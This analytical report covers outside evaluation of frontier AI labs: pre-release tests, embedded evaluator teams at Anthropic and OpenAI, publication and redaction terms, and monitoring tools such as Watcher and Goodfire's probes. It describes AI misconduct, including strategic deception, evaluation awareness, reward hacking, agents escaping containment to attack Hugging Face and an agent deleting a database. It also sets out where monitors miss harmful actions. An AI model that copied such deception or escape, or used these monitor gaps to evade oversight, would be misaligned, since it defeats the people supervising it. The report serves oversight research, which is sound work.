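None of the testers' reports used for the table describes a lab cancelling or delaying a release because of the tester's findings. OpenAI says outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but its examples are of extra evidence and improved methods, such as the changes to its retraining tests on gpt-oss. The US government had the clearest outside influence on the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* reports that OpenAI limited the preview to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

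Smaller changes are probably common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that outside testers helped look for gaps in the safeguards, and that when someone reports a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), OpenAI reproduces it, mitigates it and tests again. Such a finding can make a model safer without affecting its release date.

Findings are more likely to matter when they come early. Apollo found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Anthropic still had time to change the model before launch, although Apollo's list does not record whether it did so or why. SecureBio measured GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards only after the limited release. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers on that test refuse more than 90%. A lab can still act on such a result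 before a wider launch, but its first customers already have the model.

Testers can also decline to give any formal assessment of a model, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The reason may have been evaluation awareness, which Apollo had already found to be strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Refusing protects the tester's reputation and shows careful readers that something is missing, but it does not stop a launch, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 anyway.

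The most consequential outside finding so far may be about a lab's safety policy and not about a release. In August 2026 Anthropic said its models had not reached the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR then studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, including data on three models completed since July and not yet released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In November it reported that progress had roughly doubled. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the threshold already looks crossed, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders will find it hard to check METR's explanation for the speed-up, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

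### Firms and models missing from the record

The public record consists mostly of organisations that got access, so it cannot show how many capable ones did not. A lab has no reason to publish the names of firms it turned away. A refused startup may keep quiet because it hopes to apply again and does not want investors to know. SecureBio was unusual in asking publicly for pre-release access in 2024.

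In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, xAI answered that it had commissioned no independent testing of its model before release. The Chinese company Zhipu AI answered that it had, but explained that it intended to share the model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to name. Zhipu described terms of more than three weeks of access with no limit on queries, but outsiders cannot check with the testers whether they received those terms because the testers are unnamed.

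The lab has usually filtered what gets published about outside testing. It chose the tester, often reviewed the text, and decided what to put in its system card. OpenAI said in response to the survey that it has the final say over the card's content. This filtering probably makes typical access look better than it is and unfavourable findings look rarer than they are. The published record also understates outsiders' influence somewhat, because a lab that retrains a model after a bad result has little reason to announce that an outsider prompted the change.

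The labs say they use so few testers because few are qualified. The Frontier Model Forum holds that assessors must show they can handle privileged access responsibly before receiving it, and should then get only the minimum information necessary. That is a reasonable security rule, but a new firm will struggle to build a record of handling sensitive models if no lab gives it access to one. Still, the shortage of people is real. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Some labs might therefore find too few good testers even if they offered access to more outside firms.

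Pre-release testing also misses models that never reach the public, unless a lab agrees to something like METR's pilot. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had no release date. OpenAI says that for GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026, it added an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it. Testing at that stage is much better than testing in the week before launch, but OpenAI describes the evaluation as part of its internal security, so an outside firm would need a role in that process to influence the decision.

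## What do teams placed inside an AI company get to see and say?

A team working inside a lab can examine models before their release, including some that the public may never use, read their training records, and ask the engineers what went wrong. Before the autumn of 2026, only a handful of outside evaluators had done this, usually for a few weeks. Then Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host larger teams for longer. Each of OpenAI's agreements covers a narrower question than METR's work at Anthropic. Most of the teams can publish conclusions that the lab dislikes, but the lab can remove some of the supporting evidence.

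### From three-week visits to embedded teams

The early placements were small. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's monitoring systems and found new weaknesses. That summer, one researcher each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks reviewing OpenAI's monitoring.

OpenAI tightly controlled the work of two visiting nonprofits, METR and Redwood. The Straits Times reports that they had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the nonprofits could not independently tell readers that it had done so. Readers of the summary therefore can't know whether it includes the most serious finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

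Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 12 September that each frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", in an essay that called on the industry to slow its progress. The team would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitment on the pace of development. The reasoning is sound, since a lab that slows down wants to know that its rivals have done the same, and it can't see inside them. Amodei committed Anthropic to the step whatever the others did, and Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would match it.

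Hard bargaining followed, and in mid-October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, which asked labs to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose limits on access and redactions.

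Anthropic announced its terms for METR the next day. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

### How a placement works

These arrangements resemble a secondment, in which an organisation lends staff to another but still employs them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms, for a six-week placement due to start in early December.

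The lab chooses the organisation. OpenAI also approves the individual staff, and can screen those from Transluce for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Screening people who will see unreleased models is reasonable, but a lab could also use it to keep out a known critic. An evaluator could discourage this by publishing how many candidates the lab turned down and why.

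OpenAI provides the devices, workspace and computing power. Transluce can also run some of its own tools and tests on the models. Working on the lab's equipment is safer, but the lab could record what the assessors look up, which matters if they are following a tip from an employee.

The two sides agree on a scope before the work begins. Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI runs after training to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Its staff will get:

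- a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally
- those models' raw chain of thought
- selected tests, and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs
- the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe enough

The word "selected" is worrying because, if OpenAI does the selecting, Transluce could end up reviewing the best tests and form too good an opinion of the rest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This publication term is one of the best in any of the agreements because it makes OpenAI's refusals public.

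Interviews are more restricted. OpenAI has drawn up a list of employees Apollo's team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio. So an employee who is not on the list cannot discuss a concern with Apollo without the company finding out. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to people not on the list.

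That restriction would matter less at a company whose staff felt free to talk. Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, CNBC reports. He is in a dispute with the company and was repeating what others had told him, so this is not strong evidence. But if he is even partly right, one advantage of the list is that the people on it know they are allowed to talk. Anthropic goes further and encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

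Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that the team noticed alarming reasoning in the spring and trained it away, Apollo could search the records of changes to the training run and publish the finding if it found confirmation there. Otherwise, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for a statement. OpenAI might refuse, and Apollo could then report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

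The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and against honest mistakes by staff who know only some of the facts. It also means interviews mostly give Apollo leads to follow up. The lost evidence will tend to concern things nobody wrote down, such as a decision not to investigate an odd result.

When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. No one outside OpenAI and its foundation decides these disputes.

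OpenAI sees Transluce's report before the public does. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Transluce has also agreed to publish no results on internal-only models, which is the most damaging restriction in the published terms. If it discovers that OpenAI's tests missed dangerous behaviour in a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it can't tell the public. The Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over the company, will receive the complete, unredacted findings, but a startup designing defences against such models will learn nothing from them.

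A secondment can also include a cooling-off period, during which an assessor who leaves may not take certain jobs. A lab might want one to stop assessors from going straight to a competitor. The public also has a reason to want one, because an assessor who hopes to work for the lab later may go easy on it. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined. Transluce's summary of its terms mentions no cooling-off period. A long ban would be hard on evaluators, because the labs are among the few employers that want their skills.

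### The terms compared

| Team | What it gets to see | Main limits on access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic: six people | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see them | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrow redactions that METR may question in public |
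| Apollo at OpenAI: six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems | Approved contacts among the staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI: six weeks | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected alignment tests, transcripts | OpenAI decides on requests for more | Results on released models only, after redaction |
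| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That training run only, in the first phase | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

Press reports disagree about one of METR's limits at Anthropic. Reuters' fuller story puts customer data, legally privileged information and architecture off limits. A shorter version carried by CNA the same day treats these subjects as grounds for redaction, as does UA.News. The difference matters because METR can take account of material it may not publish, but only if it has seen it. The descriptions could both be right if Anthropic withholds the material by default and also removes it from METR's reports when METR comes across it.

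METR's access at OpenAI is narrow but may be very deep. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within the agreed limits, METR will set its own priorities and choose its own searches and experiments. That should make it much harder for OpenAI to steer METR towards reassuring material, at least within this run.

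Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public. The third tier, which so far includes only METR, adds employee-like access and has publication rights similar to those of the second.

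SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. A new firm would probably have to start in the first tier too, and could publish its first findings, which it needs to build a reputation, only if Anthropic agreed. On Anthropic's scale, Apollo's placement at OpenAI would be in about the second tier, since Apollo can publish unfavourable findings but can't look around as freely as an employee.

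The terms vary so much that it is hard to compare one team's report with another's. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. METR told Reuters that its report on Anthropic will also describe the scope, access and other limits of its work. If every team followed one standard, a reader could quickly check who chose the transcripts or whether staff could speak in private. But a team can describe its conditions under a standard without meeting it, and the forum can't force a lab to offer better ones. AEF-1 will probably help evaluators most in negotiations, because they can ask for a published minimum instead of making up their own.

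### What METR could publish about Anthropic

The OpenAI pilots have not produced findings yet. The best evidence of what a lab will let a well-informed outsider say comes from METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, says the study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The study still shows how the approach works in practice.

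In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with everyone else.

In November the public got the conclusions but, after Anthropic's redactions, much less of the evidence. METR's full report to Anthropic was about 100 pages long. METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had cut important evidence, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss. But METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

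Readers lose more from these cuts because the evidence was unclear. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Its main estimate is that Anthropic's scores on a capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 1.1, progress would hardly have sped up. Outsiders would need the missing evidence to decide which end of the range to believe, and METR said that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

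In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what is driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. This is a good argument for redacting evidence of the speed-up, because that evidence largely describes how to achieve it. It would be much less persuasive if Anthropic made similar cuts to a report on how it contains its agents.

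Anthropic did let METR contradict it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and said the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had reasons to avoid a public disagreement. But investors may be pleased to hear that a company's progress has doubled, so a report of badly contained agents would be a better test of whether Anthropic tolerates contradiction.

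The embedded programme should allow fewer redactions. For the November study, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Under the October terms, it can require only "narrowly defined" redactions. An explanation of why research has sped up does not obviously count as customer data, legal advice or model architecture, so METR's embedded team should be able to publish more evidence of this kind. Anthropic could still interpret "architecture" broadly, and METR's first report under the new terms will show whether it does.

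### Altman's promise and OpenAI's pilots

Altman promised "employee-like access", but OpenAI's agreements do not provide it. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Its account is especially credible because it wants to do a second, broader assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, which gives it a reason to avoid criticizing the company.

Other critics focus on the teams' limited access. Sydney Von Arx complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack, that the scopes were very narrow, and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She values these conversations because employees can point out what assessors are missing. Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak worked with outside evaluators until OpenAI dismissed him, so he knows the subject well but also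 has a grievance. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He reads this as an apparent retreat from the pledge, but hopes that OpenAI will use the pilots as a step towards fulfilling it.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

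Ahmad's point is fair. A team that can sample the checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run may learn more about that run than most OpenAI employees know. A narrow scope also gives a small team a realistic chance of finishing its work. The point about standards is weaker, because OpenAI could have copied the terms Anthropic had announced a month earlier or the proposal METR had published the day before Anthropic's announcement.

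The pilots don't give outside teams the chance to discover something beyond the agreed question. An employee who reads internal messages might notice that another team has switched off a safeguard, or that people are joking about an agent that keeps getting out. Transluce's staff, reviewing alignment tests, would have no particular reason to come across either. This is a serious gap for containment work because the Hugging Face attack had several causes, and a team assigned to one could have missed the others.

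### Six people in a company of thousands

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He welcomes METR's access but expects the team to use most of its capacity keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports while designing its own tests. In his experience of large security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, but nobody should draw conclusions about the rest. Gyges makes a similar point by comparing the whole of METR, which has about 35 employees, with Anthropic, which has thousands. John Strand, who owns another security firm, is more enthusiastic and hopes the arrangement will become standard.

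The placements have grown quickly. Each of the early visitors did about three weeks of work. METR's study of Anthropic's progress took about 28 person-weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, and included about fifteen interviews. Apollo's six people will provide about 100 person-weeks over four months if they work full time. METR's six at Anthropic would provide nearly 300 in a year.

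Even 300 weeks is little compared with what a large lab produces, so the teams will have to choose what to read and use AI models to read much of the rest. Anthropic gave METR free model time for the November study, and METR used most of it for data analysis. Models let the teams cover more material, but the Hugging Face investigators had already found that a model can be bad at judging agents like itself.

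A small team can, however, estimate how much it is missing. Suppose two assessors search the same monitoring system without comparing notes. One finds 10 weaknesses, the other finds 8, and 4 of them are the same. The second assessor has found 40% of what the first one found. If the two searches were independent and every weakness was equally easy to spot, the second assessor's 8 should also be about 40% of the total, which would then be about 20. Together they have found 14, so about 6 remain.

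Both assessors are likely to find the obvious weaknesses, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the true number remaining is probably more than 6. The method is most useful when the overlap is small. If the two assessors had only 1 weakness in common, the estimated total would be 80, and a lab that had fixed all 17 known weaknesses would still have an estimated 63 left to find. Estimates from numbers this small are very rough, but they are more useful than a list of findings with no indication of how many weaknesses there might be in total.

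Krell's test is whether Anthropic adds embedded staff as its models become more capable. METR can't supply enough people alone, because sending six to each of five frontier labs would take 30, almost its entire staff. So a lab that wants bigger teams will have to admit more organisations. This is outside firms' best argument for being let in, provided they can meet the labs' standards on security and independence.

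### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei noted in his essay that regulatory supervisors sometimes work alongside bank employees, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. The comparison holds as far as daily work goes. An examiner who works in the building for years learns which reports matter and whom to ask, and the company can't put everything in order beforehand as it might for a short visit.

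Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. They work for the government, and a bank can't decline to be examined. In the United States, obstructing a bank examination is a crime, and a regulator can order a bank to change its practices. If METR decides that one of Anthropic's models is dangerous, it can tell Anthropic and the public, but Anthropic can carry on.

Gyges argues that METR is no meaningful check on Anthropic, because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time and METR's staff know this. He also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. His point about revocable access is correct, but he goes too far when he calls the banking comparison a malicious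 lie. Amodei offered banking as a precedent for embedding people and did not claim that METR would have a regulator's authority, though many readers probably came away thinking it would have something close to that.

Redactions are also more serious at a lab than at a bank. Bank examiners generally keep their findings confidential, but depositors still benefit because the regulator can act on those findings. An embedded evaluator has no such power. Its only influence comes from customers, legislators and the lab's own staff reacting to what it publishes, and each redaction reduces that influence.

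A contract could reduce the difference slightly by requiring the lab to give several months' notice before ending a placement and allowing the evaluators to publish their account of why it ended. A lab that intends to keep its evaluators would lose almost nothing by agreeing to these terms.

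## Can a firm's software go where its staff cannot?

A lab can run an outside firm's software even if it won't let the firm's staff in. The lab installs the program, which monitors agents or analyses a model, on its own machines, so the weights and logs stay inside. However, the firm may never learn how well its product works there.

Apollo's Watcher and Transluce's Docent analyse what agents do, while Goodfire's platform analyses a model's internals. Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI appears to be the only public case of a frontier lab adopting one of these three products for its internal models.

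### Where the software runs

| Design | Where the logs go | What the firm learns | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The firm's cloud | Whatever the customer's use of the product reveals | The standard versions of Watcher and Docent |
| Software installed at the customer | The customer's own machines | What the customer chooses to report | Self-hosted Watcher; Docent by special arrangement |
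| Software installed with the firm's engineers beside it | The customer's own machines | What the engineers see and may take away | Goodfire at OpenAI |

A hosted service suits the firm best, because the firm can see faults and fix them. The standard version of Watcher connects to Apollo's cloud, which scores the agents' actions and stores each session's history, according to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*. Transluce's Docent also runs on Transluce's servers by default. *Self-hosting* explains that the nonprofit focuses its engineering on the hosted version but will work with companies whose data can't leave their own systems. A frontier lab is unlikely to send its internal transcripts to a startup's cloud, because they are full of training code and research plans.

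Installing the software at the lab solves most of this problem, but self-hosted software can still send data outside. Watcher uses other AI models to score what an agent does, and its default scorers require accounts with Anthropic and Google, according to Apollo Research's technical guide, *Watcher*. If OpenAI installed Watcher with these defaults, it would send its agents' work to two rivals. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* says that large customers can use models they host themselves instead. A lab would almost certainly do so.

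### Who uses Watcher and Docent

Apollo Research (2026) introduced Watcher in February, with the networking company Tailscale as a partner. Watcher monitors Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The technical guide lists no frontier lab as a customer. Apollo is working with the teams at Anthropic and OpenAI that build the agents' own approval systems, so that Watcher is compatible with those systems. This helps customers who use both, but it does not mean that either lab runs Watcher on its internal agents.

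Docent summarises, groups and searches agent transcripts. Some teams use it to compare a model's behaviour across checkpoints and find out why its test results have changed, according to Transluce's *Welcome to Docent*. Transluce reports that some users have also looked for unwanted behaviour in reinforcement learning runs. Frontier labs do both, but so do many smaller developers, and it is unclear whether any frontier lab uses Docent.

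Transluce might bring Docent into OpenAI in December, because it has permission to use some of its own tools during its six-week placement there. The published terms do not name Docent, though, and OpenAI might stop using it when the assessors leave.

### Goodfire at OpenAI

Goodfire is sending interpretability researchers to OpenAI along with its platform. According to OpenAI's description of the engagement, quoted by Mowshowitz, the main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment." The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make its models safer. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work progresses.

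According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, Goodfire's work with OpenAI will focus on "model forensics". Goodfire will analyse a model's internal computation during training to look for known risks and unusual behaviour, including problems that ordinary monitoring might miss. Its researchers will have access to internal signals from the training process.

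Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) suggests what this could look like. The company reports finding a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and building probes to detect it. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and scores it. If a model's results on coding tasks suddenly improve during training and the probe's scores rise at the same time, the researchers can check whether the model has learned to program better or to cheat, before OpenAI trains it further.

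The platform probably runs on OpenAI's machines. It needs access to a model's internal activity, which would be risky to send elsewhere. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists a secure, on-site environment among its protocols.

Mother Jones calls the details of Goodfire's assessment the vaguest of the four that OpenAI announced, and complains that nobody has defined "deep access". That criticism is fair if the engagement is judged as an independent assessment. Apollo has promised two reports on stated questions, while Goodfire has committed to publish without specifying what it will report or when. But Goodfire's findings go straight to the people who train the models, so its work may well be the most likely of the four to change how OpenAI trains them.

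### The path of one alert

Suppose a lab installs Watcher on its own machines to monitor its coding agents, and an agent told to fix a slow test decides to delete a shared database.

1. The agent asks to run the deletion command. Watcher intercepts the request before anything happens.
2. Built-in rules settle familiar cases immediately. A small, fast model scores the requests that remain, and a slower model with more context judges any that are still doubtful.
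3. If the score is very high, Watcher blocks the command and tells the agent why. If it is lower but still worrying, Watcher asks the engineer to approve or refuse.
4. The lab's server stores the session. Another monitor periodically reads a longer stretch of it and scores it from 1 to 10, looking for patterns that no single action would reveal, such as an agent drifting away from its task.
5. If the score passes a limit set by the lab, the security team gets a message naming the kind of problem, the agent and the user, with a link to the transcript. Somebody reads it and decides whether the danger was real.
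6. The lab may send Apollo a summary. The self-hosted version stores sessions with the customer instead of Apollo, so Apollo might get a monthly table of alerts and the reviewers' verdicts, or nothing at all.

Apollo estimates that Watcher makes an agent's work take 1 to 5% longer. Most safe actions clear the early stages in under two seconds.

### What the firm cannot measure

A monitor can flag a harmless action or miss a harmful one. A firm that sees no data from the lab cannot measure how often either mistake happens.

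Suppose the lab's agents take 1 million actions a day and the monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them. Reviewing those 1,000 false alarms at five minutes each would take about 83 hours a day, the full working day of more than ten people. If the agents also take ten harmful actions a day and the monitor catches eight, fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss alerts without reading them properly.

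A second monitor can reduce the load. Suppose it reads only the alerts, dismisses 95% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the real ones. People then have about 57 alerts a day to read, including about seven real ones, but the whole system catches 72% of the harmful actions instead of 80%. The lab needs reliable figures to decide whether having fewer alerts to read is worth missing more harmful actions.

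The firm's figures come from outside the lab, such as from customers who use public agents. If the false-alarm rate at the lab is 0.3%, the lab gets 3,000 false alerts a day, and its engineers may turn down the monitor's sensitivity. The firm could keep advertising the original figures without knowing that anything had changed.

Misses are harder to measure, even for the lab, because reviewers see only the actions that the monitor flags. In the example, two harmful actions a day go unnoticed among roughly 999,000 that raised no alert, and a random check of 10,000 of those would have about a 2% chance of finding either. A more practical test is to stage harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 80 of 100, the true catch rate for such actions is probably between 71% and 87%. The lab learns less from this test about real misbehaviour that looks different from the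 staged actions.

Published results on probes show how much the false-alarm rate matters. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* tested probes that flag high-stakes conversations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probes caught about 43% of them, compared with about 55% for a large language model given the same job. At a million actions a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms. However, the probes use about a million times less compute, so they make a good first filter before a slower monitor.

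The same experiments suggest a way to tune a monitor without taking data out of the lab. The researchers measured the probability that a probe would score a random high-stakes conversation above a random ordinary one. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used raised this probability from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97. A firm could therefore supply a program that retrains the monitor, and the lab's staff could label a few hundred examples and run the program themselves for each new model. But dangerous actions are much rarer than high-stakes conversations, so a lab might have to stage many of its examples.

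Goodfire has already built a monitor without training it on a customer's real data. The Japanese internet company Rakuten wanted to find personal information in messages to its AI agent, and Goodfire trained the detectors on invented messages to avoid using real people's details. It then compared how well different detectors still worked on real messages. Somebody still had to check the detectors on real data, which was fairly easy because personal information is common. Attempts to escape a lab's network should be much rarer, so a detector for them would probably be harder to check.

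Changing the model can also disrupt a monitor that scores actions from 1 to 10, because a threshold chosen for one model may produce far too many alerts or too few with another. Apollo has found that models from different companies have different biases as monitors. If a lab replaces Watcher's default scorers with its own unreleased model, Apollo can't tune the product for a model it has never used. The lab would have to do the tuning itself or let Apollo's engineers in.

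A useful compromise would be for the contract to require a regular summary giving the false-alarm rate, the share of staged actions the monitor caught, and the date of any model change. Percentages would give the firm most of the information it needs without revealing how many agents the lab runs. The firm would still have to trust the figures unless it checked them with something like the secure enclaves covered in the next section.

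### Tests the lab runs for an outsider

An outside firm can send a lab a test instead of a product. The firm writes instructions for building the test, a checklist for confirming the lab built it properly, and as much of the scoring code as it can. A coding agent inside the lab fills in the details from the lab's real systems, such as the permissions an agent would have and the monitoring it would face. The lab then runs the test on its internal models. The firm never sees the systems, yet the test resembles the lab's real work much more closely than anything the firm could build alone.

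The lab shares no trade secrets and can read every instruction before running anything. The arrangement also takes little staff time if the coding agent works well. If the agent builds the test wrongly, an engineer has to repair it, and the outside firm can't look at the result to find the fault. Firms could catch many faults beforehand by testing their instructions on public code.

The lab also decides what to report. It could run ten tests and send back only the eight reassuring results. As a partial remedy, the two sides could agree beforehand that the firm may publish how many tests it sent and how many results it received. Readers would then know that two results were missing. Even if the lab publishes nothing, its own safety team may learn something useful from the tests.

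### Software from a small supplier

A program that reads every agent's transcript is an attractive target for spies, and one that can block actions can also disrupt the lab's work. Using a small firm's software also creates supply-chain risk, because an attacker could secretly alter the software and reach every lab that installs it.

Apollo supplies self-hosted Watcher as prebuilt packages, which customers can download directly or first copy into their own internal store, according to Apollo Research's *Watcher Self-Host*. Customers do not build it from the source code during setup, so they have to trust that the packages contain only what Apollo intended. A frontier lab could ask for the source code, build the software itself and run it on machines with no outside connection. It would also have to check every update, and if a check were slow, the lab could end up using an old monitor on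 a new model.

### Labs that build their own

The labs already make much of what outside firms sell. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which probes pass suspicious cases to a reviewer model, then to investigating agents, and finally to a person. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of Codex.

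When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through this system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is weak evidence about future attacks, because OpenAI already knew what this one looked like. In a more persuasive case from September, a model reached the live internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither shows how often the system misses something.

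Google has also developed its own probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that its findings helped Google deploy probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Labs that would rather not write everything themselves can use free software, such as the open-source tool that UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes for analysing agents' transcripts.

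A lab's engineers can tune a monitor on real logs every day. They may also have a better model to build it from. monika_j and Hobbhahn wrote in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (November 2026) that developers often build their monitors from internal models. An outside firm that relies on public models could well have a weaker monitor than the lab's.

Apollo's best answer is that a monitor from a different company is less likely to share an agent's blind spots. Watcher can combine models from several companies for this reason. This helps an ordinary business, but a frontier lab can't easily use it because it won't want to send its internal transcripts to a competitor. The lab could run another developer's open-weight model on its own machines, but that model would be less capable.

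Outside firms may therefore have more influence by testing the labs' monitors than by selling replacements. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* describes two such pilots in 2026, on Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review, which check the actions of the labs' coding agents. Apollo found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system and is working with the company to reduce them. In October Apollo said it would concentrate on embedded evaluations, which put its own staff inside a lab, because they give a more complete picture of a monitoring system. Apollo also sells monitoring software, so this decision is good evidence that the software isn't enough on its own.

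### Alerts that nobody has to act on

A lab that installs a monitor is not obliged to use it everywhere. Monika_j and Hobbhahn list six claims that an evaluator should test about a lab's monitoring, beginning with whether it covers every setting in which the lab uses its models internally. Watcher alone can't establish that, because it has no record of agents the lab never connected to it.

The lab also controls the settings. Watcher lets a company's administrators lock them so that individual engineers can't weaken the rules, but a lab's administrators work for the lab. They can raise the threshold for alerts, switch the monitor off for an urgent training run, or read a warning and carry on. An outside firm with no staff in the building and no right to a summary would probably not find out.

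## Can secure computing let outsiders study weights without taking them?

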